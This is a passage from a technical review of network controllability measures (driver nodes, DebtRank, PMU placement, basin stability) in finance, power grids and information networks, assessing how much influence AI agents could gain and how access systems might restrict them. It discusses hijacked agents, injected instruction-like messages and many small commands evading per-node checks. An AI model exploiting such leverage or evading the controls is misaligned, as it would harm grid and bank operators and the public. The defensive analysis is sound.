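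They also tested whether the ranking could guide protection. In one simulation, they increased the banks' total equity by 5% and divided the new capital according to the ranking. In another, they gave every bank 5% more equity. The ranking worked significantly better when the system amplified losses, while the equal percentage increase worked slightly better when it didn't. The ranking was stable from 2014 to 2016, with correlations between years above 0.9, which is encouraging for practical use. It was stable partly because it uses annual balance sheets, which change much less than individual loans do.

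Grigat and Caccioli's test is closer to the leverage question than a driver count is, because it specifies a harmful outcome and examines what it would take to cause it. But its inputs are losses on assets outside the interbank market, not commands that an agent could send. The linear model also tends to overestimate losses, and it doesn't account for banks' reactions or intervention by authorities.

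Supervisors already use reverse stress tests, though in a different form. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked each of 110 banks to devise a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by three percentage points, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026). Supervisors can learn from this what each bank thinks could hurt it, but the exercise doesn't search for the smallest combination of shocks that would hurt them all.

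### The data each method needs

| Measure | What it calculates | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Driver status | Where independent signals could enter to give full control | Which banks lend to or pay which others |
| Control centrality | How many dimensions of the state one bank can steer alone | The same map |
| DebtRank | The share of economic value that one institution's distress could affect | Sizes of exposures, capital and economic values |
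| Network reverse stress test | The smallest shocks that cause a chosen loss | Sizes of exposures, capital, a rule for passing on losses, a target loss and a time limit |

According to the 2013 commentary, one advantage of the search for drivers is that it doesn't need exact link strengths, because financial data are hard to measure. In interbank lending, however, it is often harder to find out which banks are linked than how strongly. Banks publish their total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but usually only supervisors can see who lent to whom. *The Physics of Financial Networks* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2021) adds that even supervisors generally see only the part of the network within their own jurisdiction.

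Researchers can fill the gap by estimating individual loans from the totals. Grigat and Caccioli used a standard procedure that, without further constraints, gives every bank a loan to every other. The resulting network is useless for finding drivers because it contains a ring through all the banks, so one signal entering at any bank is enough to control the network. Loss estimates can be less sensitive to these assumptions. When Grigat and Caccioli repeated their analysis with only 60% of the possible links, the overall results were very similar.

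The 2015 version of DebtRank averages over 100 plausible networks rather than relying on a single guess. An analyst could likewise report how often each bank is a driver across such networks. But that frequency would reflect the estimation method as much as the market, since a few misplaced loans can change which banks are drivers.

Even a complete map of loans between banks would omit important connections. Banks that hold the same investments can harm one another without any contract between them, because if one has to sell, the price falls and the others lose money. The 2021 review by Bardoscia and colleagues describes research on Mexican banks in which looking at only one type of connection underestimated total systemic risk by up to 90%. Adding up separate estimates for each type didn't give the right total either, because the risks interacted.

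### Checks against real events

No later study appears to have tested whether banks identified as drivers went on to have an unusual effect on real lending or payments. Such a test might compare what happened to other banks when a driver and a similar non-driver each had an outage. The rise in the share of e-MID's top lenders that were drivers coincided with a crisis, but that doesn't show those lenders caused anything.

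DebtRank has somewhat better support. Battiston and colleagues compared it with three other measures, and only DebtRank rose clearly well before the peak of the crisis. But they made the comparison afterwards, on one crisis, and the emergency loans were meant to prevent the defaults whose effects the scores describe. The top 15 banks in Grigat and Caccioli's ranking include 10 of the 15 European banks that regulators then classified as globally important. This is a reasonable check on the ranking, but it tests agreement with regulators' judgement rather than with observed failures.

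None of these studies applies the analysis to AI agents that trade or make payments. Their nodes are whole banks, while an agent may control only the timing of some payments at one bank, or have similar permissions at several. If three banks share a payment agent, one false warning could delay payments at all three, and a driver list that treats the banks separately wouldn't show that. A trading agent's sales would affect other banks mainly through prices, and maps of loans or payments don't include those links.

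## What the method finds in power networks

The method needs only a wiring diagram, and engineers can map the physical lines of a power grid. That map shows where power can flow, but it doesn't show how a change at one node affects the others or which nodes an AI agent can send commands to.

### Why the lines are a poor guide to influence

Electricity divides among all the paths open to it, according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws. Suppose identical lines join three nodes in a ring. Node 1 generates 90 units of power, node 3 consumes them, and node 2 only passes power on. The direct line from node 1 to node 3 carries 60 units, and the longer route through node 2 carries 30. If node 2 then starts to consume 30 units and node 1 raises its output to 120 to meet the demand, the flow on the direct line rises to 70, even though that line doesn't connect to node 2.

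Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and colleagues (2011) point out in *Comparing the Topological and Electrical Structure* that simple maps leave out these electrical connections. Measures that count routes on the map can also mislead. Pagani and Aiello (2012) note in *The Power Grid as a Complex Network* that power need not take the shortest path, so the node on the most shortest paths doesn't necessarily carry the most power.

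An analyst could try to fix this by drawing a link for every influence, however indirect. Nearly every node would then link to nearly every other, and a network that dense can be controlled with only one signal. The driver count would therefore depend on how the analyst defined a link.

Automatic protection causes a different problem. In the linear model, the inputs vary but the table of link strengths, A, stays fixed. On a real grid, relays disconnect lines that carry too much current. Each disconnection removes a link and redistributes the flows over the remaining lines, so the wiring diagram depends on the grid's state. Operators also intervene to contain the failure. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) write in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* that a perfect model of a spreading failure would include the rotating machines,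 the relays, the nonlinear flow equations and the operators' behaviour. All existing models simplify these to some extent.

The calculation of driver nodes does not account for an agent that opens a switch, because switching changes the matrix A in the linear model. It covers only inputs to the model, such as an agent's adjustments to a generator's output.

Commands and measurements travel over a control network whose layout differs from that of the power lines. Substations with no line between them may take commands from the same software, and neighbouring substations may be run by different companies. A map of power lines therefore doesn't show an agent's reach, which depends on the accounts and software it can use.

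### Driver nodes in grids

Liu and colleagues analysed 37 networks in 2011, including a power grid. About a third of the grid's nodes needed their own signal, a share between those of the dense social networks and the gene networks.

The matching method works with directed links, but power can flow either way along a line, and each end affects the other. Suppose one line joins node 1 to node 2 and another joins node 1 to node 3. If both links point away from node 1, the network is the familiar star and needs two signals. It needs only one if one link points in and the other out, which makes a chain, or if each line counts as two links, one in each direction. The analyst's choice of link direction can therefore halve the driver count without any change to the grid.

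In *The Controllability of Power Grids in Comparison with Classical Complex Network Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2016) studied several real grids and found that most driver nodes had only one or two links. Some grids needed a far higher share of drivers than random networks with the same number of nodes, while others needed the same share or less. These results fit the earlier finding that drivers tend to avoid hubs, but we can learn little about power grids from them, partly because poorly connected nodes are so common in grids. In the three large North American grids that Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues examined, the average node had about 2.5 links.

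Those grids also differ from the model networks that researchers often use to reason about hubs. In a grid of 41,228 nodes, the best-connected node had 29 links. The best-connected node in an artificial "scale-free" network of the same size, a type dominated by hubs, had 419. Getting from one node to another took about 32 steps on average in the grid, compared with 11 in a random network. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the standard random, small-world and scale-free models may all be misleading for power systems. A general result about hubs in such models may therefore not apply to a grid.

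Two earlier studies of the western US grid found different distributions of links. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues attribute the difference to artificial nodes that one study added to represent local power distribution. Many of the drivers in other networks are surplus end points, so adding nodes at the edge of a map could raise its driver count considerably.

The objection about self-dynamics is more serious. Cowan and colleagues include power grids among the networks whose nodes have self-dynamics. If each node has an independent self-link, the number of signals needed for control falls from a third of the number of nodes to one. In a connected grid with two-way lines, that signal can enter at any node.

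Identical self-dynamics would leave the count unchanged, so it matters how alike the nodes of a grid are. A common model of a grid's behaviour from moment to moment is the swing equation, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *On structural and dynamical factors determining the integrated basin instability*, give as:

d²θᵢ/dt² = Pᵢ − αᵢ dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The sum covers the nodes j connected to node i by a line. θᵢ is the phase of node i, or how far its alternating current runs ahead of or behind the grid's standard rhythm. Pᵢ is the power the node puts in, or takes out if negative. αᵢ is the damping, which slows any departure from the standard frequency, and Kᵢⱼ is the capacity of the line between nodes i and j.

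Near an operating point, the sine is almost proportional to the difference between the two phases. Each node's equation then includes its own phase, multiplied by the combined strength of its lines. The lines therefore give each node self-dynamics, even if every machine on the grid is identical.

Take the three-node star again, with two-way lines of strengths k₂ and k₃ from the centre to the outer nodes. Give all three nodes the same damping and put one input at the centre. The determinant that decides whether the input can control the star is then proportional to

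k₂ · k₃ · (k₃ − k₂)

One signal is enough unless the two lines have exactly the same strength, which would be unusual on a real grid because lines differ in length and capacity. The driver fraction of a third is therefore hard to defend as a property of the grid, and grids are closer to the case that Cowan and colleagues describe.

The count of one isn't a practical guide either, because large grids contain many nearly equal strengths, which require enormous inputs just as nearly equal decay rates do. An operator might conclude from the first count that an agent at one node could do little, or from the second that it could do anything.

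### Power dominating sets

Grid engineers also look for a small set of important nodes, but their aim is to measure the grid. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a sensor that measures the voltage at a node and the current in every line attached to it. *Domination in graphs with bounded propagation* (2008) explains that most measurement systems need a device at every node, whereas PMUs can cover a grid with fewer, which matters because they are expensive. It adds that electricity companies have installed PMUs since 1988.

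Haynes and colleagues turned the placement of PMUs into a problem about graphs. Benson, Ferrero and colleagues (2015), in *Zero forcing and power domination for graph products*, give a simplified version of the rules:

1. A PMU observes its own node and all the neighbours of that node.
2. If an observed node has exactly one unobserved neighbour, that neighbour becomes observed too. Repeat until nothing changes.

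The second rule works because the currents at a node have to balance. If an engineer knows all but one of them, they can find the last by subtraction and then calculate the voltage at the other end of that line. A set of PMU locations that lets engineers observe the whole grid is called a power dominating set. One PMU at the end of a row of nodes is enough to observe the whole row, however long, because the engineer can work out each node from the ones before it. An ordinary dominating set, which uses only the first rule, would need a PMU for every three nodes.

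Finding a minimum power dominating set is much harder than finding a maximum matching, though some papers on infrastructure security treat the two problems as equivalent. A computer can find a maximum matching quickly, even in a very large network. *Power domination in maximal planar graphs* (2017) reports that deciding whether a grid has a power dominating set of a given size is NP-complete, even for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. A quick way to translate this problem into maximum matching would therefore give a fast method for every NP-complete problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

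The answers also differ in small examples. The table gives the size of the smallest set of each kind for three abstract networks with two-way lines. The driver counts leave out self-dynamics. The "comb" is a row of 300 nodes, each with its own dead-end neighbour.

| Network | Driver nodes (N_D) | Power dominating set | Ordinary dominating set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of 300 nodes | 1 | 1 | 100 |
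| Star with 100 outer nodes | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Comb with 600 nodes | 1 | 100 | 300 |

The number of PMUs needed to observe a network doesn't limit the number of signals needed to control it, or vice versa. One PMU at the centre of the star observes the whole network, but controlling it takes 99 signals. One signal is enough to control the comb, because every node in the row can pair with its dead-end neighbour, which makes the matching complete. But a PMU can't observe far along the comb, because each node in the row leads to two unobserved nodes, its dead end and the next node in the row.

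A weaker relation does hold, based on the colouring game for strong structural controllability. Mathematicians call this game zero forcing, and its rule is the same as the second rule for PMUs, with black for observed and white for unobserved. Benson and colleagues state that a set of nodes is power dominating if and only if starting the game with the set and its neighbours black eventually turns every node black.

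*Zero forcing number, constrained matchings and strong structural controllability* (Trefois and Delvenne, 2014) shows that, in networks where every node has self-dynamics, the smallest sets that win the game are also the smallest sets of input nodes that guarantee control for all nonzero link strengths. These sets correspond to constrained matchings, not to ordinary maximum matchings. A matching is constrained if no other matching pairs up exactly the same nodes. Finding the largest constrained matching is NP-hard, so this version of the control problem is hard in the same way as placing PMUs.

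If an engineer gives a separate input to every node in a power dominating set and to every neighbour of those nodes, the inputs can control the network for any nonzero link strengths. N_D therefore can't be larger than the number of those inputs. This upper limit can be very loose. It is 101 for the star, where 99 signals are enough, and at least several hundred for the comb, where one is enough.

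Measurement and control are easy to confuse because they are closely related. Liu and Barabási explain that sensors at a set of nodes can reveal the whole state of a linear network if and only if inputs at those nodes could control the same network with all its links reversed. But each sensor in that theory follows one node over time. A PMU also measures the currents in all the lines attached to its node, so it can take the place of several such sensors.

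Liu and Barabási note that an ordinary dominating set is enough to control a network if every link runs both ways and each chosen node can control all its outgoing links separately. The centre of the star could then steer all 100 outer nodes independently. Separate control of each link may suit a device that sends a different message to each neighbour, and some proposals for access control build on dominating sets. It doesn't suit a substation, which can't choose how much power flows down each of its lines.

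Inconsistent definitions add to the difficulty. Cowan and colleagues define a "power dominating set" as the smallest set of nodes from which paths lead to every other node. By that definition, any single node is a power dominating set in each network in the table. Liu and Barabási describe PMU placement using only the first rule, which makes it a search for an ordinary dominating set. A reader who combines a list of nodes from one of these papers with a theorem from another could easily draw a false conclusion about a grid.

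NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so engineers can still find good sets in practice. For ordinary dominating sets, Liu and Barabási describe a procedure that starts at the network's dead ends and simplifies it step by step. If nothing is left, the answer is exact. The greater obstacle for studying agents is that these sets identify good places to measure the grid, and a good place for a sensor may have little influence over it.

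### Wiring measures and simulated blackouts

Two studies using similar US grid data had reached opposite conclusions about which kinds of node mattered most. Hines and colleagues therefore tested whether measures based on wiring agree with a model that includes the physics. They used a standard 300-node test network and 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes. They had removed the locations from the data, so the results do not identify real sites.

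In each network, they removed up to ten nodes one after another, either at random or in an order set by one of four rankings. After each removal, they calculated three measures of damage:

- The average distance between nodes, counted in links.
- Connectivity loss, the average share of the grid's generators that a node can no longer reach.
- The size of the resulting blackout, meaning the total demand that the grid had to stop serving.

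The first two use only the map. Blackout size comes from a simulated cascade. After each failure, the model recalculated the flows using a linear approximation of the physical laws and disconnected any line that stayed overloaded, repeating this until no more lines failed. If the grid broke into pieces, the model rebalanced supply and demand in each piece by adjusting generators, shutting some down, or cutting off customers.

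Averaged over many simulations, the three measures followed similar trends, and all showed that the grids were more vulnerable to some deliberate orders of removal than to random failures. But the measures agreed poorly for individual simulations. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 over all the simulations, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. When calculated separately for each of the five removal methods, the correlation ranged from 0.138 to 0.621.

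Connectivity loss roughly indicated the smallest blackout to expect, but many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators led to very large blackouts. An operator who used the map to decide which failures were harmless would therefore sometimes be badly wrong. The three measures also disagreed about which order of removal did the most damage.

Hines and colleagues advise against relying on wiring measures alone, because doing so could lead operators to spend money protecting the wrong things. They recommend measures that account for how power flows and where generators and consumers are.

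This comparison is between models, and the blackouts are simulated. The cascade model simplifies the grid by using linear flow equations and replacing operators with fixed rules. But it includes how one overload causes another, which the map leaves out. I have more confidence in the finding that the measures disagree than in the exact size of any simulated blackout.

Hines and colleagues did not test driver nodes. But a driver calculation uses even less information than their measure of connectivity loss, which distinguishes generators from other nodes. It also identifies the nodes needed to steer a network, while a blackout is a disruption. There is no reason to expect it to predict blackouts better than the measures they tested, though only a test could show how much worse it would do.

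### Structure and dynamic stability

Cascade models like this one treat a failure as a series of steady states and leave out the transitions between them, when generators may lose synchrony. An alternating-current grid works only if all its nodes run at the same frequency, usually 50 or 60 cycles per second, and a disturbance at one node can disrupt that synchrony across the whole grid.

Kim and colleagues use basin stability, a measure that Menck and colleagues introduced. They apply random disturbances to one node's phase and frequency, simulate the grid's response with the swing equation, and record whether the whole grid returns to a common frequency. The node's basin stability is the share of disturbances, from 0 to 1, from which the grid recovers.

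The score depends on how much power the lines can carry. More capacity usually makes a network more stable, but earlier work had found networks in which it sometimes made them less stable. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated the score over a wide range of capacities, using 500 random disturbances per node at each level, and added up how far it fell below 1. They did this for small networks of five nodes and for a standard test grid of 24 nodes.

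Wiring did predict part of the result, since bottlenecks in the network were associated with lower stability. Large amounts of power entering or leaving at a node were also associated with lower stability, but a wiring diagram doesn't show these amounts. Two grids with identical maps could therefore differ in stability because their power stations differ in size. Kim and colleagues suggest that grid designers could improve stability by spreading generation evenly and avoiding bottlenecks.

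The two approaches also differ on the effect of adding lines. Kim and colleagues cite studies of Braess's paradox in power grids, in which removing a connection can improve how well the network carries its load. Adding a line could therefore make the grid work worse, even though it can never raise the number of driver nodes.

Basin stability is closer than a driver count to the kind of leverage that worries a grid operator, because it measures whether a disturbance at one node upsets the whole system. But it counts every disturbance in the chosen range equally, however unlikely, and the simulations gave every node the same damping and left out relays and operators. Each score also takes hundreds of simulations to compute. Finally, the method tests random disturbances at single nodes, while an agent's commands may be small, repeated and spread over many devices. Even a grid with high scores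 at every node could therefore be vulnerable to a poorly chosen sequence of commands.

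## What the method finds in information networks

"Information network" can mean routers that carry data, programs that depend on one another, or people who influence one another. A maximum matching is computed the same way for all three, but the quantities that change in them behave quite differently.

### Data, software and people

According to Liu and Barabási, the state of a communication system is the amount of information that each node processes. A linear model is reasonable while the network has spare capacity. Suppose node 1 sends messages through node 2 to node 3, and node 2 can forward 100 a second. If node 1 increases its rate from 80 a second to 90, node 3 receives 10 more. If node 1 increases its rate from 100 to 110, node 3 receives no more, and the extra messages queue at node 2 until its memory fills and it starts discarding them. So the linear model fails once the network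 is congested, which is when an operator would most want to know what an agent could do. An agent that changes the routes also changes the links themselves, as does an agent that opens a switch on a grid.

In a network of software, the state could be each program's response time. Suppose program 3 needs responses from programs 1 and 2. If it calls them one after the other, its response time includes the sum of theirs, a linear relationship. If it calls both at once, it waits only for the slower one, so if program 1 takes 100 milliseconds and program 2 takes 300, program 1 could take twice as long without delaying program 3. If program 1 is only a backup for program 2, it has no influence until program 2 fails. A diagram of the programs' dependencies can look the same in all three cases. In many such diagrams, the arrows also point from a program to what it needs, opposite to the direction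 of influence.

When the nodes are people, it is harder to choose what their state should represent. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, a study of a criminal intelligence network, suggests opinion, wealth or a general tendency to commit crime. A given map yields the same driver nodes for all three, even though wealth and opinion spread differently. People who give away money have less of it afterwards, while people who share an opinion still hold it.

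Opinion does have a simple linear model, in which each person's view drifts towards the views of those they listen to. This is a plausible approximation for small changes of mind. But the pull towards another person's view weakens as the two views get closer, so each listener has self-dynamics. As with the outer nodes of the star, one signal can then steer two listeners separately, unless they change their minds at exactly the same rate.

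The *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) proposes driver nodes for someone who wants to influence opinions in a social network but can reach only a few people directly. It describes the underlying model as diffusion. If opinions do diffuse, the listeners have self-dynamics (how each person's opinion changes depends partly on their current opinion), and the usual driver count is wrong. A campaigner also rarely needs to set each person's opinion separately.

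### Driver nodes on the internet, the web and social networks

The three networks that the 2011 study by Liu and colleagues listed under "internet" are maps of a peer-to-peer file-sharing system, in which users' computers connect directly to one another, not of the routers and cables that carry internet traffic. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) lists the driver fractions that Liu and colleagues' method gives for these networks, which are between 0.55 and 0.58. We can infer little from them about who could steer traffic on the internet as a whole.

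The web results vary more. Driver nodes make up 0.677 of the pages on one university's website but only 0.317 on another's. The first site has about 4.6 links per page and the second about 8.2, which fits the general finding that sparse networks need more signals. But density doesn't fully explain the variation, because a network of political blogs has nearly 13 links per blog and a driver fraction of 0.471.

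A web page's state has no obvious meaning, though it could be the number of people reading the page. If readers choose links independently, twice as many readers on one page will send about twice as many to the next, so a linear model works fairly well. But readers leave some pages sooner than others, which gives the pages different self-dynamics, and the driver count falls sharply, as it did in the star. The figure of 0.677 therefore can't mean that someone who wants to steer readers would have to control two thirds of the pages separately.

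For a blog, the state might instead be the writer's opinion. A link may show that the writer has read the linked blog, in which case influence runs against the arrow. Reversing every arrow would leave the driver fraction at 0.471 but could change which blogs are drivers.

The driver fraction varies even more widely among social networks, so the label "social network" is almost useless for predicting how many driver nodes a network has. In one online messaging network of 1,899 people, the fraction is 0.323. On Wikipedia's talk pages, where users leave messages for one another, it is 0.968, or about 2.3 million of 2.4 million users. The trust networks described earlier also varied widely.

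### When the state sits on the links

Nepusz and Vicsek's own model, mentioned earlier, puts the state on the links. Each node works like a switchboard: it combines the signals that arrive on its incoming links and sends a separate result down each outgoing link. For an outgoing link j, the equation is

dxⱼ/dt = Σₖ wₖⱼxₖ − τⱼxⱼ + σuⱼ

Here xⱼ is the signal on link j, and the sum covers every link k that arrives at the node where j begins. The number wₖⱼ is how strongly that node passes the signal from k on to j, and τⱼ is how quickly the signal on j fades. The last term is the input, where σ is 1 for a driver node and 0 for any other node. Whoever controls a driver node can adjust each of its outgoing links separately.

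Driver nodes can be found by counting links, because a node is a driver if it has more outgoing links than incoming ones. This rule comes from treating signals as travelling along routes that together use every link exactly once. A node with three incoming links and five outgoing ones can continue three routes, so two new routes have to start there. The only exception is a connected part of the network in which every node has equal numbers of incoming and outgoing links, such as a ring, where any one node can serve as the driver.

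The table compares the driver fractions from the two models.

| Network | Nodes | State on nodes | State on links |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing (three maps) | 8,717 to 10,876 | 0.552 to 0.578 | 0.334 to 0.344 |
| First university website | 325,729 | 0.677 | 0.271 |
| Second university website | 281,904 | 0.317 | 0.665 |
| Political blogs | 1,490 | 0.471 | 0.509 |
| Online messages | 1,899 | 0.323 | 0.216 |
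| Wikipedia talk pages | 2,394,385 | 0.968 | 0.022 |
| Slashdot trust network | 82,168 | 0.045 | 0.323 |
| Manufacturing organisation | 77 | 0.013 | 0.597 |

With the state on the nodes, the first university website needs about twice as large a share of drivers as the second, but with the state on the links it needs less than half as large a share. The manufacturing organisation goes from one driver in the node-based model to 46 in the switchboard model. Nepusz and Vicsek explain that 75–80% of the connections in organisations like this one run in both directions. In the node-based model, a two-way pair forms a small loop that needs no signal of its own. In the switchboard model, the pair adds one incoming and one outgoing link to each person, so only the one-way links affect who is a driver. Somewhat more than half of the 77 people have more one-way links going out than coming in.

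As a random network gains links, the driver fraction falls towards zero in the node-based model but rises towards one half in the switchboard model.

The results differ partly because the two models count different things. The star needs two signals in both models. The node-based model sends them to two nodes and counts two drivers, while the switchboard model sends both through the centre and counts one. Wikipedia's talk pages have few drivers in the switchboard model partly because each driver can supply many signals. An AI agent that can write to each recipient separately has more independent control than one that can only post a notice for everybody to read, even if both reach the same people.

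Self-dynamics complicate this model too. Nepusz and Vicsek leave the fading of signals out of their driver count because they hold that it makes no difference, which is true if every signal fades at the same rate but not always if the rates differ. In a network with the links 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4, their rule makes nodes 1 and 2 both drivers. If the signals on 2→3 and 2→4 fade at different rates, Kalman's test shows that node 1 is enough, for the same reason that one signal could control two bedrooms that lost heat at different speeds. The switchboard fractions in the table, like the node-based ones, may therefore be too high for real systems.

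The right model depends on the network. A router can send different data to each neighbour, so the switchboard model suits it better. A public post reaches all its readers in the same form, which is closer to the node-based model, but its author may also send private messages, which fit the switchboard model better. Nepusz and Vicsek advise researchers to choose the model carefully before studying a real network, because the choice can greatly change the results.

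### Corruption and driver nodes in legislatures

People can also change their connections when they learn that influence is valuable. *Political corruption and the congestion of controllability in social networks* (Solimine, 2020) proposes that politicians who expect corrupt payments compete to raise their control capacity, which is the share of the smallest driver sets that include them. If so, corruption should change the number of driver nodes in a legislature's network.

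Solimine tested this on networks of legislators in different countries. The networks' structures differ considerably even within a single year, as Austria's and Sweden's did in 2002, so the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries. As corruption increased, full control of the network took more driver nodes, as Solimine had hypothesized. Solimine calls this "hierarchical congestion", because so many people are trying to reach the top of the hierarchy at once.

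Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect this. The control capacities of a network's nodes add up to N_D, because every smallest driver set has N_D members. In the star, they are 1, ½ and ½, which add up to 2. One node can gain capacity while another loses it, but if every node gains, the number of driver nodes has to rise.

The evidence for corruption as the cause is weaker. In Solimine's simulated networks, small changes in the rules for forming links had large effects on controllability, mostly by changing the number of links. The cost of forming a link mattered most, while people's tendency to connect with their contacts' contacts had little effect. Anything that leads legislators to form fewer links could therefore raise the driver count. For example, if a new voting system had that effect and was introduced in the same years as corruption rose, the data could show the same pattern.

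A higher driver count also doesn't make a legislature harder to corrupt, since a briber usually needs only enough votes to pass one bill. The more useful lesson for studying AI agents is that links between people may change. If people learn that an agent has influence, some will seek it out and others will avoid it, and a map drawn beforehand won't show those changes.

### AI agents placed at random among people

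Another way to influence a network is to put many agents inside it. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (PNAS, 2026), Fu, Chen and Christakis asked how many agents would best encourage the people around them to cooperate. The people are simulated, and each one either cooperates or defects with neighbours.

In the main simulation, the payoffs are equivalent to a game in which a person who cooperates loses 2 and gives the neighbour 7. Two cooperators therefore gain 5 each, and two defectors get nothing. Defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, although everybody would be better off if all cooperated. From time to time, a randomly chosen person copies a neighbour's strategy, with a slight preference for neighbours who have done well.

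The network has 800 nodes, each with four neighbours, and agents occupy a randomly chosen share of them. The agents follow a fixed rule, and in the basic model nobody copies them. "Neutral" agents give their neighbours nothing. Agents modelled on tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns whatever treatment it receives, give cooperators 5 and defectors nothing. If c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit to the neighbour and k is the number of neighbours, cooperation wins out over defection in the long run once the share of tit-for-tat agents exceeds

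p* = (kc/b − 1) / (k − 1)

With the numbers above, this is about 5%. Neutral agents need a share of about 17%. They do nothing themselves, but they help by taking up places in the network, which leaves cooperators with fewer defectors next to them.

Adding agents increased cooperation until they made up roughly 40–50% of the network, then reduced it. Too many agents prevent cooperators from forming clusters and leave defectors with fewer cooperating neighbours to copy. The formulas matched the simulations well except at very high shares of agents, where few people were left. They assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy, which Fu and colleagues note may not hold in more realistic settings.

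Fu and colleagues studied a different problem from finding driver nodes. They chose how many agents to use and placed them at random, whereas a driver-node calculation determines where to apply inputs. They aimed for a high average level of cooperation, while full control requires the ability to set every node's state. Their agents follow a fixed rule, but control theory allows inputs to take any value at any moment. Adding agents made the simulated people less cooperative, although adding inputs to a linear network can never make it less controllable. Fu and colleagues argue that traditional control theory often gives nodes little or no agency, while people respond strategically to attempts to influence them.

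The result is also a weak example of leverage, since the agents occupy almost half the network. The 5% threshold is a stronger one. By the same mathematics, agents that rewarded defection strongly enough would make cooperation rarer. So an operator who checked only whether each agent held an important position could miss the combined effect of many agents in ordinary positions.

Position may still matter, and Fu and colleagues call the choice of strategic positions an important open question. *Nodes with the highest control power play an important role* more directly links nodes' control power to the level of cooperation that a directed network finally reaches.

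### Influence within groups of AI agents

Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models powered the agents. Some agents were slow to punish defection, some punished it for a limited time, and some always cooperated. The researchers placed them at random or at hubs, and again found that cooperation needed a minimum share of agents and that a higher share worked best. These simulations concern how AI agents influence simulated people, not one another, and they don't use controllability to choose the agents' positions.

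To apply structural controllability to a group of AI agents that exchange messages, an analyst would first have to reduce each agent's state to a number, such as its probability of recommending that a valve be closed. A linear model of that number would probably be poor, because ten messages about the weather may leave it unchanged, while one sentence that the agent mistakes for an instruction may raise it from almost zero to almost one. Agents can also send a different message to each recipient, so the switchboard model would often suit them better than the node-based one.

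Groups of agents are also unusual in that many may be copies of the same model. Like the identical bedrooms, two copies with the same instructions and histories respond alike to the same messages, apart from chance variation, so the sender can't steer them separately. The sender therefore lacks full control, but the similarity also makes both copies more likely to accept the same bad message if the sender is mistaken or hijacked.

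## Using the analysis to restrict agents' access

Nobody appears to have published a system that sets AI agents' permissions by controllability. The closest precedent is *Policy Enforcement System for Secure Interoperable Control in Distributed Smart Grid Systems* (Alcaraz, Lopez and Wolthusen, 2016). It combines structural controllability with role-based access control, in which people and programs get their permissions from a role such as "operator".

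### An access system for smart grids

A smart grid connects control networks that belong to different companies, and staff or software at one company may need to reach a device at another. In the proposed system, the requester's company confirms their identity and issues a token that lists their roles and the action they want. A decision point that the companies share then checks the request against its rules. If the request passes, the decision point issues a second token that allows the action through the destination network's gateway.

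The roles come from IEC 62351-8, an international standard for power systems. It defines seven roles, including viewer, operator, engineer, installer and security administrator, each with its own rights. For example, operators and security administrators can send control commands. Engineers can configure servers and open files but can't control equipment.

Alcaraz and colleagues also restrict access by type of device, which they divide into driver nodes, sensors and actuators (devices that carry out commands, such as valves and switches). Their driver nodes are controllers, such as the units that run a substation, and accept every kind of request. Actuators only take commands and sensors only report data, so the system refuses an operator who tries to control a sensor.

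Driver status determines which actions are possible at a node, but it doesn't affect how strictly the system guards that node, and the system doesn't rank driver nodes by influence. It finds them using power dominating sets, which solve a different problem from maximum matching, and it picks every candidate except the gateway at random. Two runs on the same map can therefore give the same device different permissions.

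Permissions also change with the network's condition. Each gateway regularly calculates the share of nodes that are "observed", meaning they are driver nodes or have a direct link from one. When links fail, this share falls and access becomes stricter. The table gives the thresholds from the tests.

| Share of nodes observed | Who can get access |
|---|---|
| Above 85% | Anyone whose role and rights fit the request |
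| 25% to 85% | Mainly operators and security administrators, including people who hold one of those roles in reserve |
| Below 25% | Nobody, because the network needs repair first |

In a second check, the gateway calculates what share of its neighbours can still reach the requested device. In the tests, this share had to be at least 10% for a control command, 30% for a report request and 60% for a request to read data, so control commands were the last to be cut off.

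Alcaraz and colleagues restrict access in a crisis to keep communication channels free for the people who can fix it, not because they distrust anyone. Part of this arrangement could backfire with AI agents, because an agent with an operator role in reserve would gain the right to send commands just as the network got into trouble, even if the agent had caused the trouble.

The tests used two groups of three simulated networks, with between 100 and 2,000 nodes each. Six software agents, which were simple programs rather than AI, made random requests for access while random disturbances changed the networks. Five had roles, and the system refused every request from the sixth, which it didn't recognise. It also refused many requests from the others, partly because they often requested actions that the device couldn't perform. In one network of 1,000 nodes, it approved 23 of the operator's 57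 requests and two of the engineer's 32, both through a reserve operator role.

Alcaraz and colleagues call their agents and thresholds "completely fictitious" and say that real ones should follow each organisation's policies. They didn't compare their system with ordinary role-based access control, so the results don't show what the network analysis contributed. For example, an identity check alone would have stopped the unknown agent. They also assume secure communication channels. If a gateway failed, all access to its network would be cut off, a problem they leave to future work.

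### Later versions

Alcaraz, Lopez and Choo (2017), in *Resilient Interconnection in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, added a second measure of the network's condition. A repaired network can have every node back under observation and still work very differently from the original, because its traffic takes other routes. They therefore count the shortest routes that pass through each link and give the link a capacity of

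H = (1 + α) × L₀

Here L₀ is the original count and α is a safety margin. The severity of the damage is how far the network's current loads exceed these capacities, and high severity restricts access in the same way as poor observation. The network also repairs itself. It reconnects a stranded node through a backup link if one is free, then tries another driver node, and as a last resort connects the node directly to the gateway.

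In simulations with 50, 300 and 900 nodes, the system refused most requests because of heavy, repeated disturbance. In the two tests with 300 nodes, it refused all 765 requests, including those from operators. These refusals limit what a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but they could also lock out the people who need to repair the network.

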